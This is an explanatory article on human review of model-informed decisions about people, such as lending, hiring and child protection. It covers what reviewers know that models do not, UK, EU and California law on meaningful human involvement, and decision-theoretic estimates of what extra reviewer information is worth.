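# Designing AI-assisted decisions so that reviewers hold information the model does not use

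## AI-assisted decisions and the information each party holds

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person that a statistical or machine-learning model informs and a human can still change. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, employers to rank job candidates, and child-protection agencies to judge which reports of abuse need an investigation. The affected person is the person the decision is about, and the reviewer is the person who considers the model's output before the decision takes effect and can change the decision. Organisations count on the reviewer to catch the model's errors. Whether the reviewer can do that depends on their skill and authority, and on whether they have any information about the case that the model did not use.

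An organisation first records facts about a case, such as income or years of experience, which are called features. The model uses patterns from past cases to turn the features into a score, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. A rule then converts the score into a recommendation, such as refusing the loan, interviewing the candidate or sending an investigator. The reviewer considers the recommendation alongside any other available information, and either accepts it or departs from it, which is called an override. The organisation later learns the outcome, but only for some cases. A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap in child protection, where the data contain the result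 of an investigation only if a member of staff decided to open one.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score applicants on the income, balances, regular outgoings and missed payments in their bank records. The model recommends refusing a self-employed house painter who missed two payments on an earlier loan in the spring, when her income fell. When the reviewer telephones, she explains that she was in hospital and has just gone back to work, with her customers still waiting. A second painter with identical figures might have lost the contractor who gave him most of his jobs. The model has to give both applicants the same score because their data is the same. The call gives the reviewer a way to distinguish them, but it would take something like a hospital letter to confirm the first painter's account.

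The reason for the missed payments is reviewer-only information, meaning information about the case that the reviewer has and the model does not use. Holstein and colleagues describe the same idea using a model that estimates an outcome Y from features X, while other features Z also influence Y but are unavailable to the model. Machine-learning researchers call Z "unobservables", which is slightly misleading because a person may observe some of them. Z can also include objective, written records. In one example from Holstein and colleagues, an algorithm uses only brain-wave recordings to predict neurological recovery in patients who are comatose after cardiac arrest, while the physician may also have a series of test results on file.

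### Same data, less, more or different

A reviewer's data can stand in four relations to the model's.

| Reviewer's data, compared with the model's | Who has something the other lacks | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Neither | The reviewer reads the bank records that the model scored |
| Less | The model | The reviewer sees the score and a short summary of the records |
| More | The reviewer | The reviewer reads the full records and telephones the applicant |
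| Different | Both | The reviewer telephones the applicant but sees only a summary of the records |

The first row is same-input review, in which the reviewer sees only the data the model used, with or without the model's output. In the last row, the two sets of data may overlap a good deal or not at all.

Researchers have studied these arrangements very unevenly. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) sorted studies comparing formulas with experts by the information each had. In the vast majority, the expert had all the formula's data, and sometimes more. They found no study in which the expert had only part of the formula's data. Their tally covers research only up to 1993, however, so it is little guide to offices today. A child-protection model may now draw on more administrative records than anyone could read during a call, while the screener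 taking the call hears things that no record contains. This is the "different" arrangement, which Holstein and colleagues treat as a standard case.

There is little evidence from workplaces, and the best of it comes from British hiring. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report based on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). One chapter, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, describes the usual set-up, in which a tool scores candidates' suitability based on what they write or how they do in tests. The hiring manager reviews the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually chooses who goes forward. Most employers regarded this as support for a human decision, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were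 using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Under UK data protection law, meaningful human involvement is the test that separates a human decision from a solely automated one.

The chapter's case study is an example of same-input review. The manager has only each candidate's rating (red, amber or green) and answers to the tool's questions. The manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. In a contrasting example, the recruiter reviews every score and set of answers, also has the candidates' CVs, and does count as meaningfully involved. Because the recruiter both takes more care and has more information, the two examples cannot show how much the CVs alone contribute.

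### How reviewers end up with the model's inputs alone

A reviewer may have no information beyond the model's largely because the data reach the reviewer through the tool. In the ICO's case study, the candidate types answers into the tool, which scores them and shows the manager the score next to the answers on a dashboard. Everything on the manager's screen has therefore passed through the tool. To give the manager more information, the employer would have to collect it elsewhere and pay someone to read it, and employers buy these tools largely to avoid that expense. The ICO remarks that such processes "are explicitly designed to reduce human labour". Similarly, a lender that phoned every applicant its model marked for refusal would lose much of the time the model had saved.

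A high volume of applications tends to have the same effect. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at either the scores or the answers of low-scoring candidates. A reviewer with access to the same data as the model may therefore see much less of it, especially for candidates facing rejection. Some employers no longer use a reviewer at this stage. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

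The missing information is also often hard to record. Holstein and colleagues point out that models lack human perceptions partly because these are difficult to put into structured data without losing the context that made them useful. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, add that some information stays undigitised for technical or economic reasons. A teacher in the classroom or a doctor at the bedside still picks up this information, but a reviewer at a screen sees only what someone entered, which is usually what the model received too.

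Reviewers may not know what information the model lacks. In interviews that Holstein and colleagues summarise, screeners on a child-abuse hotline said they were unsure which information the model had, and wanted the software to tell them. Somebody has to decide which features go to the model, which to the reviewer and which to both, a task called feature allocation. If no one does, the allocation defaults to whatever the tool happens to display. The ICO was already advising system designers to think about feature allocation in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

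### Different information and different ability

Hemmer and colleagues distinguish two reasons a reviewer might improve on a model. The first is an information asymmetry, in which the two start from different information. A model that reads X-rays works only from the pixels, for example, while the radiologist can also talk to the patient. The second is a capability asymmetry, in which both have the same information but one interprets it better. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which loan officers used financial data on 60 firms to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and a statistical formula was right 82% of the time.

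Training or more time might have helped those loan officers read the figures better, but neither would help a reviewer who has only the house painter's bank records, because the records are consistent with both the hospital stay and the lost contract. Better models can erode any advantage people have in interpreting shared data, but they can't supply a fact that nobody has collected. An information asymmetry is seldom permanent, though, because somebody can ask for the missing fact. The lender could add a box for "reason for missed payments" to its form and feed the answer to the model, and the reviewer who telephoned would then have much less information that the model lacked.

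Information overlap is the share of one party's information that the other already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that overlap reduces what the AI's output can add, even for a decision-maker who combines all the information perfectly. Overlap also reduces what the reviewer can add. If the reviewer spends the call going over income and outgoings, the lender pays for a conversation that reveals only what the bank records already showed.

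*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that the framework behind the two asymmetries is highly general and does not distinguish reliance on a system from complementarity, in which a person and a system do better together than either does alone. The objection seems fair, since the labels indicate where an improvement could come from but not whether one will appear. They are still useful for reading the research. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, criticize some experiments for ruling out, by design, any chance that people have information the model lacks. If reviewers in such an experiment add nothing, the result concerns their capability and does not show what they might have added after a telephone call. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based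 Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, takes from their taxonomy the working rule that one should identify the concrete source of the expected gain, rather than assume that pairing a person with a model will produce one.

### Meehl and the broken leg

People were debating what a person can add to a formula decades before offices used machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts with fixed formulas at combining information about a person. His main ground rule was that both should work from exactly the same data, so that the comparison would test only how they combined it. He found about 20 studies, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert. In his 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl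 refers to a later review of 136 studies, no more than 5 percent of which favoured the expert.

The same book contains the best-known case for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that past cases provide almost no data for estimating one. A broken-leg cue is therefore a rare, decisive fact about one case that a statistical model has no input for.

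Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes depart from a formula, but he doubted that they would judge well when to do so. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they are wrong more often than right when they depart from it.

Parole decisions in Pennsylvania show that extra information can be of little use. Dawes and colleagues recount that interviewers there met each prisoner in 1977 and 1978, had the earlier staff reports, and rated the risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted how the parolees behaved over the following year; the largest correlation was .06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions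 and recent breaches of prison rules, with no information from the interviews, reached a correlation of .22, which is also weak.

Dawes encountered the problem in graduate admissions at Oregon. He had shown that a cut-off on simple measures could remove more than half of the applicants the committee would reject and none it would accept. The following year, he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included some from below it who had a particular strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes explained that for each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test used the committee's own ratings rather than later success, so it cannot prove that the strengths were worthless. It does show that a fact that seems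 exceptional in one applicant's file can be common among the other applicants.

Most of the results in which human judgement beats a formula come from medicine. In a 1989 study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients, taken histories and read the test results predicted better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severe illness. Dawes and colleagues replied that such a comparison cannot separate the doctor's judgement from the doctor's additional data. They argued that the formula might do better if it included the bedside observations, and noted that its successor, APACHE-III, had since outperformed such judgement at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Their advice works for facts that recur often enough to code and count, but not for broken legs, which are by definition too rare.

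Some facts that should change a decision will reach it only through a person, but a person free to act on those facts will also act on others that should change nothing. The house painter's hospital stay falls somewhere between the two. A broken leg almost certainly rules out the cinema, whereas a hospital stay only makes lasting money trouble less likely, and many applicants who have missed payments will have an explanation ready when a reviewer calls. A reviewer who never calls will refuse the painter who has recovered, while one who calls everyone and believes most of what they hear will overturn many correct refusals.

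## What the law asks of a reviewer's information

A lender deciding whether its reviewer should telephone the house painter has to consider data protection law as well as accuracy. The UK and the EU both place conditions on significant decisions about a person that a system makes without real human involvement. Organisations that use a human reviewer usually expect these conditions not to apply, but the ICO has warned that they may still apply if the reviewer has only the model's data.

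### The ICO's passage on additional factors

In its guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO warns that training and monitoring reviewers will not be enough to address automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without using one's own judgement. Organisations also need controls from the design stage. Designers must think about which features they expect the model to use and which additional factors the reviewer should take into account. In the ICO's example, the model uses a job applicant's years of experience, while the reviewer assesses other aspects of the application, such as the quality of the writing.

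The ICO adds that if reviewers can only access or use the data the system used, "arguably they are not taking into account other additional factors". Their review may then not be meaningful enough, and the decision may count as solely automated. Where necessary, organisations should consider how to capture additional factors, for instance by having the reviewer deal directly with the affected person.

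According to the ICO's *About this guidance*, "must" generally marks a legal duty and "should" marks good practice, which an organisation can ignore without penalty if it complies with the law in some other way. The guidance is not a statutory code. Under this passage, designers have a duty to think about feature allocation, but the advice to capture further information is only a "should", qualified by "where necessary". The conclusion about same-input review is hedged with "arguably" and two uses of "may". An organisation that gives its reviewer nothing extra is therefore taking a legal risk of uncertain size, but it isn't breaking a rule.

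The idea dates from *Automated Decision Making*, an April 2019 blog post by Binns and Gallo, then a research fellow and a policy adviser at the ICO. They wanted to help organisations avoid inadvertently having their AI decisions classed as solely automated. In their hiring example, which differed from the later one, the reviewer would assess skills that an application form cannot capture, perhaps in a face-to-face interview, and consider the interview alongside the model's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's summary. Taylor Wessing's *ICO focuses on AI and biometric data* (2019), a law firm summary, likewise took the post to mean that reviewers without additional data may not be reviewing meaningfully.

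In 2019, the reviewer was to learn something from outside the application, but under the later guidance the reviewer reads another part of it. That made sense when a typical model used a few numbers and not the prose, but a language model can read and score a covering letter. If an employer now buys such a tool and asks a recruiter to judge the candidate's writing, it follows the ICO's example exactly, yet the result is same-input review.

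### The argument, premise by premise

Without its hedges, the ICO's reasoning goes like this:

1. A significant decision stays outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if a human is meaningfully involved in it.
2. A reviewer is meaningfully involved only if they take additional factors into account, on top of the recommendation and the input data.
3. A reviewer who has only the model's data takes no additional factors into account.
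4. Therefore a significant decision that rests on same-input review is solely automated.

Premise 1 is secure. It was the ICO's reading of the older law, and Parliament has since written it into the UK statute.

Premise 2 is much weaker. The ICO presents it as a summary of existing guidance from itself and from European regulators. That guidance requires reviewers to form their own view of what the recommendation is worth, look at all the input data and consider other factors. The European guidelines on automated decisions, which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, give an example in which a system produces what amounts to a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors in making the final decision. The guidelines conclude that this decision is not based solely on automated processing. But premise 2 requires that a decision reviewed without other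 factors falls inside the rule, and the example shows only that a review with them is enough to take a decision outside it.

Data Protection Report takes a practical defence of premise 2 from the 2019 post, which is that reviewers who have no other information tend to rely on the system's output. This may well be true of most offices, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and an organisation could try to show that its own reviewers are an exception. Suppose a loan officer who has only the bank records works through each one, finds that the model has misread some irregular income, and overrides it. It would be odd to call her decision solely automated because she had no further documents. Nor does having more information ensure that a reviewer uses it, since a recruiter may have every candidate's CV on file and never open one.

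Whether premise 3 is true depends on what counts as a "factor". A reviewer who has only the painter's bank records could still consider that painters get less outdoor work in wet weather, or that the lender's own policy favours patience about a short dip in income. These are not new facts about her, but the model may leave both out. If such considerations count as additional factors, a reviewer can supply them from the same data and premise 3 is false. If only new facts about the case count, premise 3 is true almost by definition, and premise 2 then requires something that the European example never did.

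The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion, which is presumably why the ICO hedged it. It is more convincing as a warning that when a reviewer has the same information the model uses, it is hard to show that the reviewer did anything.

### The draft test of March 2026

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published new draft guidance on automated decision-making, which it abbreviates to ADM. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement has to be active and not a token gesture, and the person involved should:

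- assess and review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO calls these criteria non-exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply them to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer also has to review each decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

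Only the last criterion concerns information, and it refers to material the decision was already based on. A reviewer who had only the painter's bank records could satisfy it. The list omits the older guidance's requirement to take *other additional* factors into account.

An example in the draft seems to confirm the omission. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the employer's HR manager reviews that data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, though it mentions no other source of information, such as a conversation with the employee or a doctor's note. On its face, the ICO is accepting same-input review here.

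The example is an easy case, though, because the clocking-in system only counts late arrivals and predicts nothing. Elsewhere in the same draft, the ICO explains that a system does not make a decision when it applies a simple rule that a human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A flag after a set number of late arrivals looks very similar. If so, the HR manager is the only decision-maker and has no machine judgement to rubber-stamp. The manager can also check the flag by reading the clock times, whereas nobody can check a credit score that combines hundreds of features just by looking at them. A manager who issued the warning without asking why the employee was late might well treat her unfairly, but that is a separate question from whether a human took the decision.

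Under the draft, a person who only enters data for a system to process does not count as meaningfully involved. If the reviewer phones the painter, types "in hospital" into a form and lets the model's new score determine the outcome, the decision rests on better facts but is still solely automated. For the call to count as meaningful involvement, the reviewer has to weigh the painter's answer and be free to act on it.

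### Reconciling the two texts

There are good reasons to read the older passage as describing a risk that grows with the complexity of the system, which would make it consistent with the newer draft. If it instead set a condition that every review must meet, the two would conflict, because the HR manager would fail that condition and the ICO passes her. The ICO introduces automation bias as one of two *additional* risk factors in more complex AI systems, and the clocking-in system is very simple. Under the draft, organisations should also consider how far a decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour), because reviewers find profiling hard to explain or challenge.

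The ICO also still uses the idea of additional factors. In its recruitment report, published on the same day as the draft, it gives an example of adequate review and describes the CVs in that example as "additional factors".

On this reading, reviewer-only information is good evidence of meaningful human involvement, but the law neither requires it in every case nor treats it as enough. A recruiter who holds the candidates' CVs but has no authority to depart from the ranking would fail the draft's third criterion. A lender whose reviewer sees only the inputs to a complex credit model could still pass, but it would have to show that the reviewer's judgement made a difference in some other way.

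Neither text settles the matter, because the older passage interprets a provision that Parliament has since replaced and the newer one is a draft.

### Article 22A and the guidance still to come

The provision in question is Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

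Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The decision must also be significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article doesn't list what a reviewer must see or consult. Its only guidance is that anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement, so they could later make a rule about the reviewer's information.

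The change also made the consequences less serious when a human review adds nothing. The old Article 22 banned significant decisions that were solely automated, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox describes the new approach as more permissive and led by safeguards. A lender whose reviewer adds nothing can now usually keep making decisions this way, provided it tells applicants about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and arranges human intervention on request. An organisation that omits these safeguards because it claims to have human review is in a worse position if the reviewer turns out to add nothing. Mondaq, a legal news site, puts the maximum fine at £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

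These safeguards are where UK guidance most clearly calls for information the model did not have. When someone asks for human intervention after an automated decision, the ICO's guidance on AI requires the reviewer to assess all relevant data, including anything the individual provides. The reviewer would then have to read the painter's hospital letter. This review happens only if the applicant asks for it, whereas review that keeps a decision out of the rules altogether has to take place in every case.

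One remaining restriction gives the lender a reason to leave some facts to the reviewer and out of the model. Under the new articles, an organisation still may not make a solely automated significant decision based even partly on special category data, which includes health data, unless it meets one of a few conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent. A hospital stay is health data, so the restriction applies if the lender adds it to the model's features and decides by the score alone. The restriction does not apply if the reviewer weighs the stay as part of a human decision, although the lender needs a lawful ground for holding health data either way. Giving the reviewer extra information also has drawbacks for the applicant. The ICO notes that privacy suffers when reviewers need more personal data to check an output, and that human review may reintroduce human biases at the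 end of an automated process.

The final version of the draft guidance has been delayed. An ICO publication plan had it due in spring 2026. The ICO (2026) then consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May, and a July copy of the ICO's list still had it among the guidance in development. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the regulator's next steps, so the final guidance had apparently not appeared by then. Until it does, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous guidance on automated decisions available alongside the draft.

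Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect until 2027, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 9 November. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which they do not have to do with ordinary guidance. If the code repeats the passage on additional factors, that passage will carry far more weight than it does now. If it keeps only the draft's five criteria, the case for giving reviewers more information will rest mainly on whether the extra information improves decisions.

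### EU law and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR is still the older kind of rule. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The word "meaningful" comes from the European guidelines, not from the article's test. Under those guidelines, the person overseeing the decision should have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.

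"All the relevant data" is a more useful standard than "the model's data" or "additional factors". A reviewer who reads only the bank records meets it if they contain everything that matters, but arguably falls short if the reason for the missed payments matters, because the records don't show it. The guidelines don't specify how far a reviewer must go to find data that the organisation doesn't yet hold.

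The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to rely on a nominal human reviewer. In December 2023, it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. A loan officer with facts of their own has at least some basis for departing from a score, but the court did not specify what an officer must know.

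The best-known ruling on what reviewers did came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. The company argued that members of a specialist risk team had looked into the cases and made the decisions themselves, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. But the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that human involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because the reviewers had no personal conversation with the drivers and Uber did not explain what qualifications the reviewers had.

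The court was deciding whether Uber had proved that real review took place, and a conversation with the driver would have been one way to prove it. It did not hold that every reviewer must speak to the affected person. Still, its reasoning is close to the ICO's concern. A fraud flag reflects a pattern in trip data, which an innocent explanation may fit just as well, and the driver is often the only person who can supply that explanation. Reviewers who never hear it can do little except confirm that the pattern is there.

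In a later dispute with Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects the fine with Article 22 and the absence of a human from the decisions. The case is under appeal, and because it concerns missing review, it is little help in judging what a reviewer would have needed to know.

### California's references to other information

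California's privacy regulations go further than the British or European texts in naming information beyond the system's output. They apply to automated decision-making technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. A business's use of technology falls outside this description if a human is involved. To count as involved, the human must know how to interpret and use the output, have the authority to make or change the decision, and review and analyse both the output and any other information relevant to making or changing it. The regulations took effect at the start of 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part.

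A reviewer who looks only at the score clearly does not meet this definition. It is less clear whether a reviewer who also reads everything the model read meets it. "Other information" means information other than the output, so the bank records behind a credit score seem to qualify. The regulations do not require the reviewer to use information the model lacked or to consult particular documents or people. It is also unclear whether a business must look for relevant information or only consider what it already has. If it need only consider what it has, the lender would not have to call the painter, even with the painter's telephone number on file.

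The duty becomes more definite on appeal. A business need not let people opt out of the technology if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to change the decision. That reviewer must consider the relevant information the person submits and may consult other sources. As in the UK, the reviewer has to consider the affected person's account only after that person has challenged the result.

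In September 2026 California also adopted a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, shows how specific a law can be about a reviewer's information. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer relying *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to compile and review other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own output, peer reviews and witness interviews. The duty to compile would have been a real addition, because the reviewer would have had to collect information as well as read it. But the examples were optional, and an employer could already have given most of them to the system. Employers have to follow the 2026 law, whose wording may differ from that of the vetoed bill.

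### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats human oversight mainly as a matter of system design. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

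Article 14 does not require the overseer to have information that the system lacks. A lender could comply with a well-designed screen that displays the painter's bank records, the score and its main causes, a warning about over-reliance and a button for refusing the recommendation. The article's rule on remote biometric identification comes closest to requiring a second, independent view. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but both may be looking at the same two photographs.

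The EDPS (2025), the supervisor for the EU's own institutions, has published a paper on what makes human oversight effective, but the paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it cannot add a duty that the Act leaves out. Article 14 does not yet bind organisations. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit and hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the same decisions in the meantime and will continue to apply alongside the Act.

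## How much a reviewer's information can add

The law doesn't settle whether calling the house painter would improve the lender's decisions. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides a way to estimate how much the call is worth, which depends heavily on how reliable the information from it is.

### Value and marginal value

The value of a source of information is how much it reduces expected loss when the decision-maker uses it optimally, compared with the best decision someone could make knowing nothing about the individual case. Expected loss measures how bad the results of decisions are, on average, over many cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* writes the value of a source S as v(S).

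An organisation that already has a model needs to know the marginal value of the reviewer's information, meaning how much better decisions could become if it added that information to what the model uses. With H for the reviewer's information and A for the model's, this is

v(H given A) = v(H, A) − v(A)

The paper defines the marginal value of an AI's advice to a person who already has their own information, but the definition also works with the roles reversed.

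A source's marginal value is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore a source that doesn't help. It can also be much larger than the source's value alone. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI use separate evidence, and each detects 70% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either source alone could be worth almost nothing. If both flag the same patient, the chance is 83.1%.

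### What the telephone call is worth

Suppose 30% of applicants with bank records like the house painter's default. Half of the applicants with such records missed payments for a one-off reason, such as a hospital stay, and 10% of them default. The other half have an ongoing problem, such as a lost contract, and 50% of them default. The lender earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default. A loan with a chance p of default earns (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, on average, so lending is profitable only when p is below 20%.

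Based on the records alone, every applicant in the group has a 30% risk, so the model recommends refusal. Refusing them all gains 0, while lending to them all would lose 0.5 per applicant. If a call always revealed the cause, the reviewer could lend to the half with a one-off cause, gain 0.5 on each of those loans, and refuse the rest. The marginal value of the call is therefore 0.25 per applicant, averaged over the whole group.

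In practice, a reviewer will sometimes misidentify the cause. If she identifies it correctly 80% of the time, one in five of the applicants she approves has an ongoing problem, and the default rate among all the applicants she approves is 18%.

| How often the call identifies the cause correctly | Default rate among applicants the reviewer approves | Gain per applicant if the reviewer acts on the call | Marginal value of the call |
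|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 18% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 26% | −0.15 | 0 |

A call that is right 80% of the time delivers only a fifth of the possible gain, and the lender has to pay for the reviewer's time out of that. A call that is right 75% of the time delivers no gain, even though it is much better than a coin toss.

In the last row, a reviewer does best to ignore the call, so its marginal value is 0. A reviewer who acts on it anyway loses 0.15 per applicant. *A Bayesian Framework* proves more generally that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, the gain people actually achieve equals the marginal value minus a penalty for using the information badly. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the extra information makes decisions worse.

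The table assumes that the call is equally accurate for both kinds of applicant, which is optimistic, because people with an ongoing problem have a reason to describe it as a one-off. Suppose everyone with a one-off cause explains it truthfully, but some applicants with an ongoing problem give an equally convincing story. Once a third of the applicants with an ongoing problem do so, the call is worth nothing. If they all do and the reviewer believes them, she lends to everyone and loses 0.5 per applicant.

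The call is also worthless if no answer could change the decision. Suppose that in a safer group, 8% of applicants with a one-off cause default and 16% of the others do. The lender should approve both kinds, so it gains nothing from the call, however much the reviewer learns.

More information may also be harder to use well. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) used data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area to simulate decision-makers. The simulated decision-makers had smaller losses when shown ten features chosen for each home than when shown all 43. The algorithm that chose the ten had access to the complete record, so the simulation supports careful selection but not withholding information at random.

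### When the reviewer reads the same records

A model uses its inputs optimally if, for every possible set of inputs, it recommends the decision with the lowest expected loss. A reviewer who has only those inputs can't improve on it. She might approve one in ten of the applicants in the 30% group, but nothing in the records distinguishes the people she picks from the rest. On average, 30% of her picks will default and each loan will lose 0.5, so v(H, A) equals v(A) and the marginal value is 0.

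Few real models are optimal, so a reviewer with the same inputs could still add something in several ways. For example, the model may fit the data poorly. Suppose the records did separate the two kinds of applicant, because one-off causes produced two missed payments in a row and ongoing problems produced missed payments months apart. A model that only counted missed payments would treat both kinds alike. A reviewer who noticed the pattern could gain the same 0.25 per applicant as a perfect telephone call. A developer could achieve the same gain by adding the pattern to the model, and would have to do so only once.

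A reviewer can also add value by knowing that conditions have changed since the lender built its model. Suppose 15% of the group defaulted at that time, so the model recommends lending. If a recession has since raised the rate to 30%, a reviewer who knows this and refuses these applicants saves the lender 0.5 per applicant until somebody updates the model. Such gains may not last. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out that organisations can measure the advantage of a person and a model working together only after they know the outcomes, and that current definitions don't specify how well this advantage should hold up when the data or the way people work changes.

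The reviewer may also be better at interpreting some of the data. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, gave people and image-recognition models the same 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise. The people and the models made different mistakes even when they were about equally accurate. Using a statistical method to combine a person's answers with a model's generally gave better results than combining those of two people or two models. However, pairing a person with a particularly weak model was not always better than pairing two people.

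This is good evidence that reviewers can, in principle, add something even when they see the same input as the model. It is weaker evidence about offices, because software combined the human and model judgments after learning how from images with known answers, and nobody had to judge when to overrule a model. The researchers also varied how much they trained the models on noisy images, so some of what people contributed may have only corrected errors that more training would remove.

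### How shared errors limit the gain

Suppose that the model and the reviewer each estimate an applicant's chance of default and are equally accurate. Their errors average out to zero and have variance s², which is the average squared error. If r is the correlation between their errors, the error variance of the average of their two estimates is

s²(1 + r)/2

Suppose each party is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. When their errors are unrelated, r is 0 and averaging halves the variance, so the average is typically wrong by about 7.1 points. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is still 0.9s² and the typical error is about 9.5 points. At a correlation of 1, the variance remains s² and the typical error remains 10 points, so the second opinion adds nothing.

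*A Bayesian Framework* models evidence as a pool of equally informative clues, from which the person and the AI each take some and average them. If they take equally many, this correlation, r, is the share of clues they have in common. A reviewer who shares 80% of the AI's evidence would then reduce the typical error by only about 5%. Treating the two estimates as separate evidence would count the shared clues twice and make the lender too confident.

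Plain averaging can do harm when one party is much less accurate. If the reviewer's error variance is four times the model's and their errors are unrelated, the average has 1.25 times the model's variance, so the lender would do better to use the model alone. Giving the model 80% of the weight would reduce the variance to 0.8 times the model's. The reviewer's information is the same in both cases, but the lender needs to know roughly how accurate the reviewer is to benefit from it.

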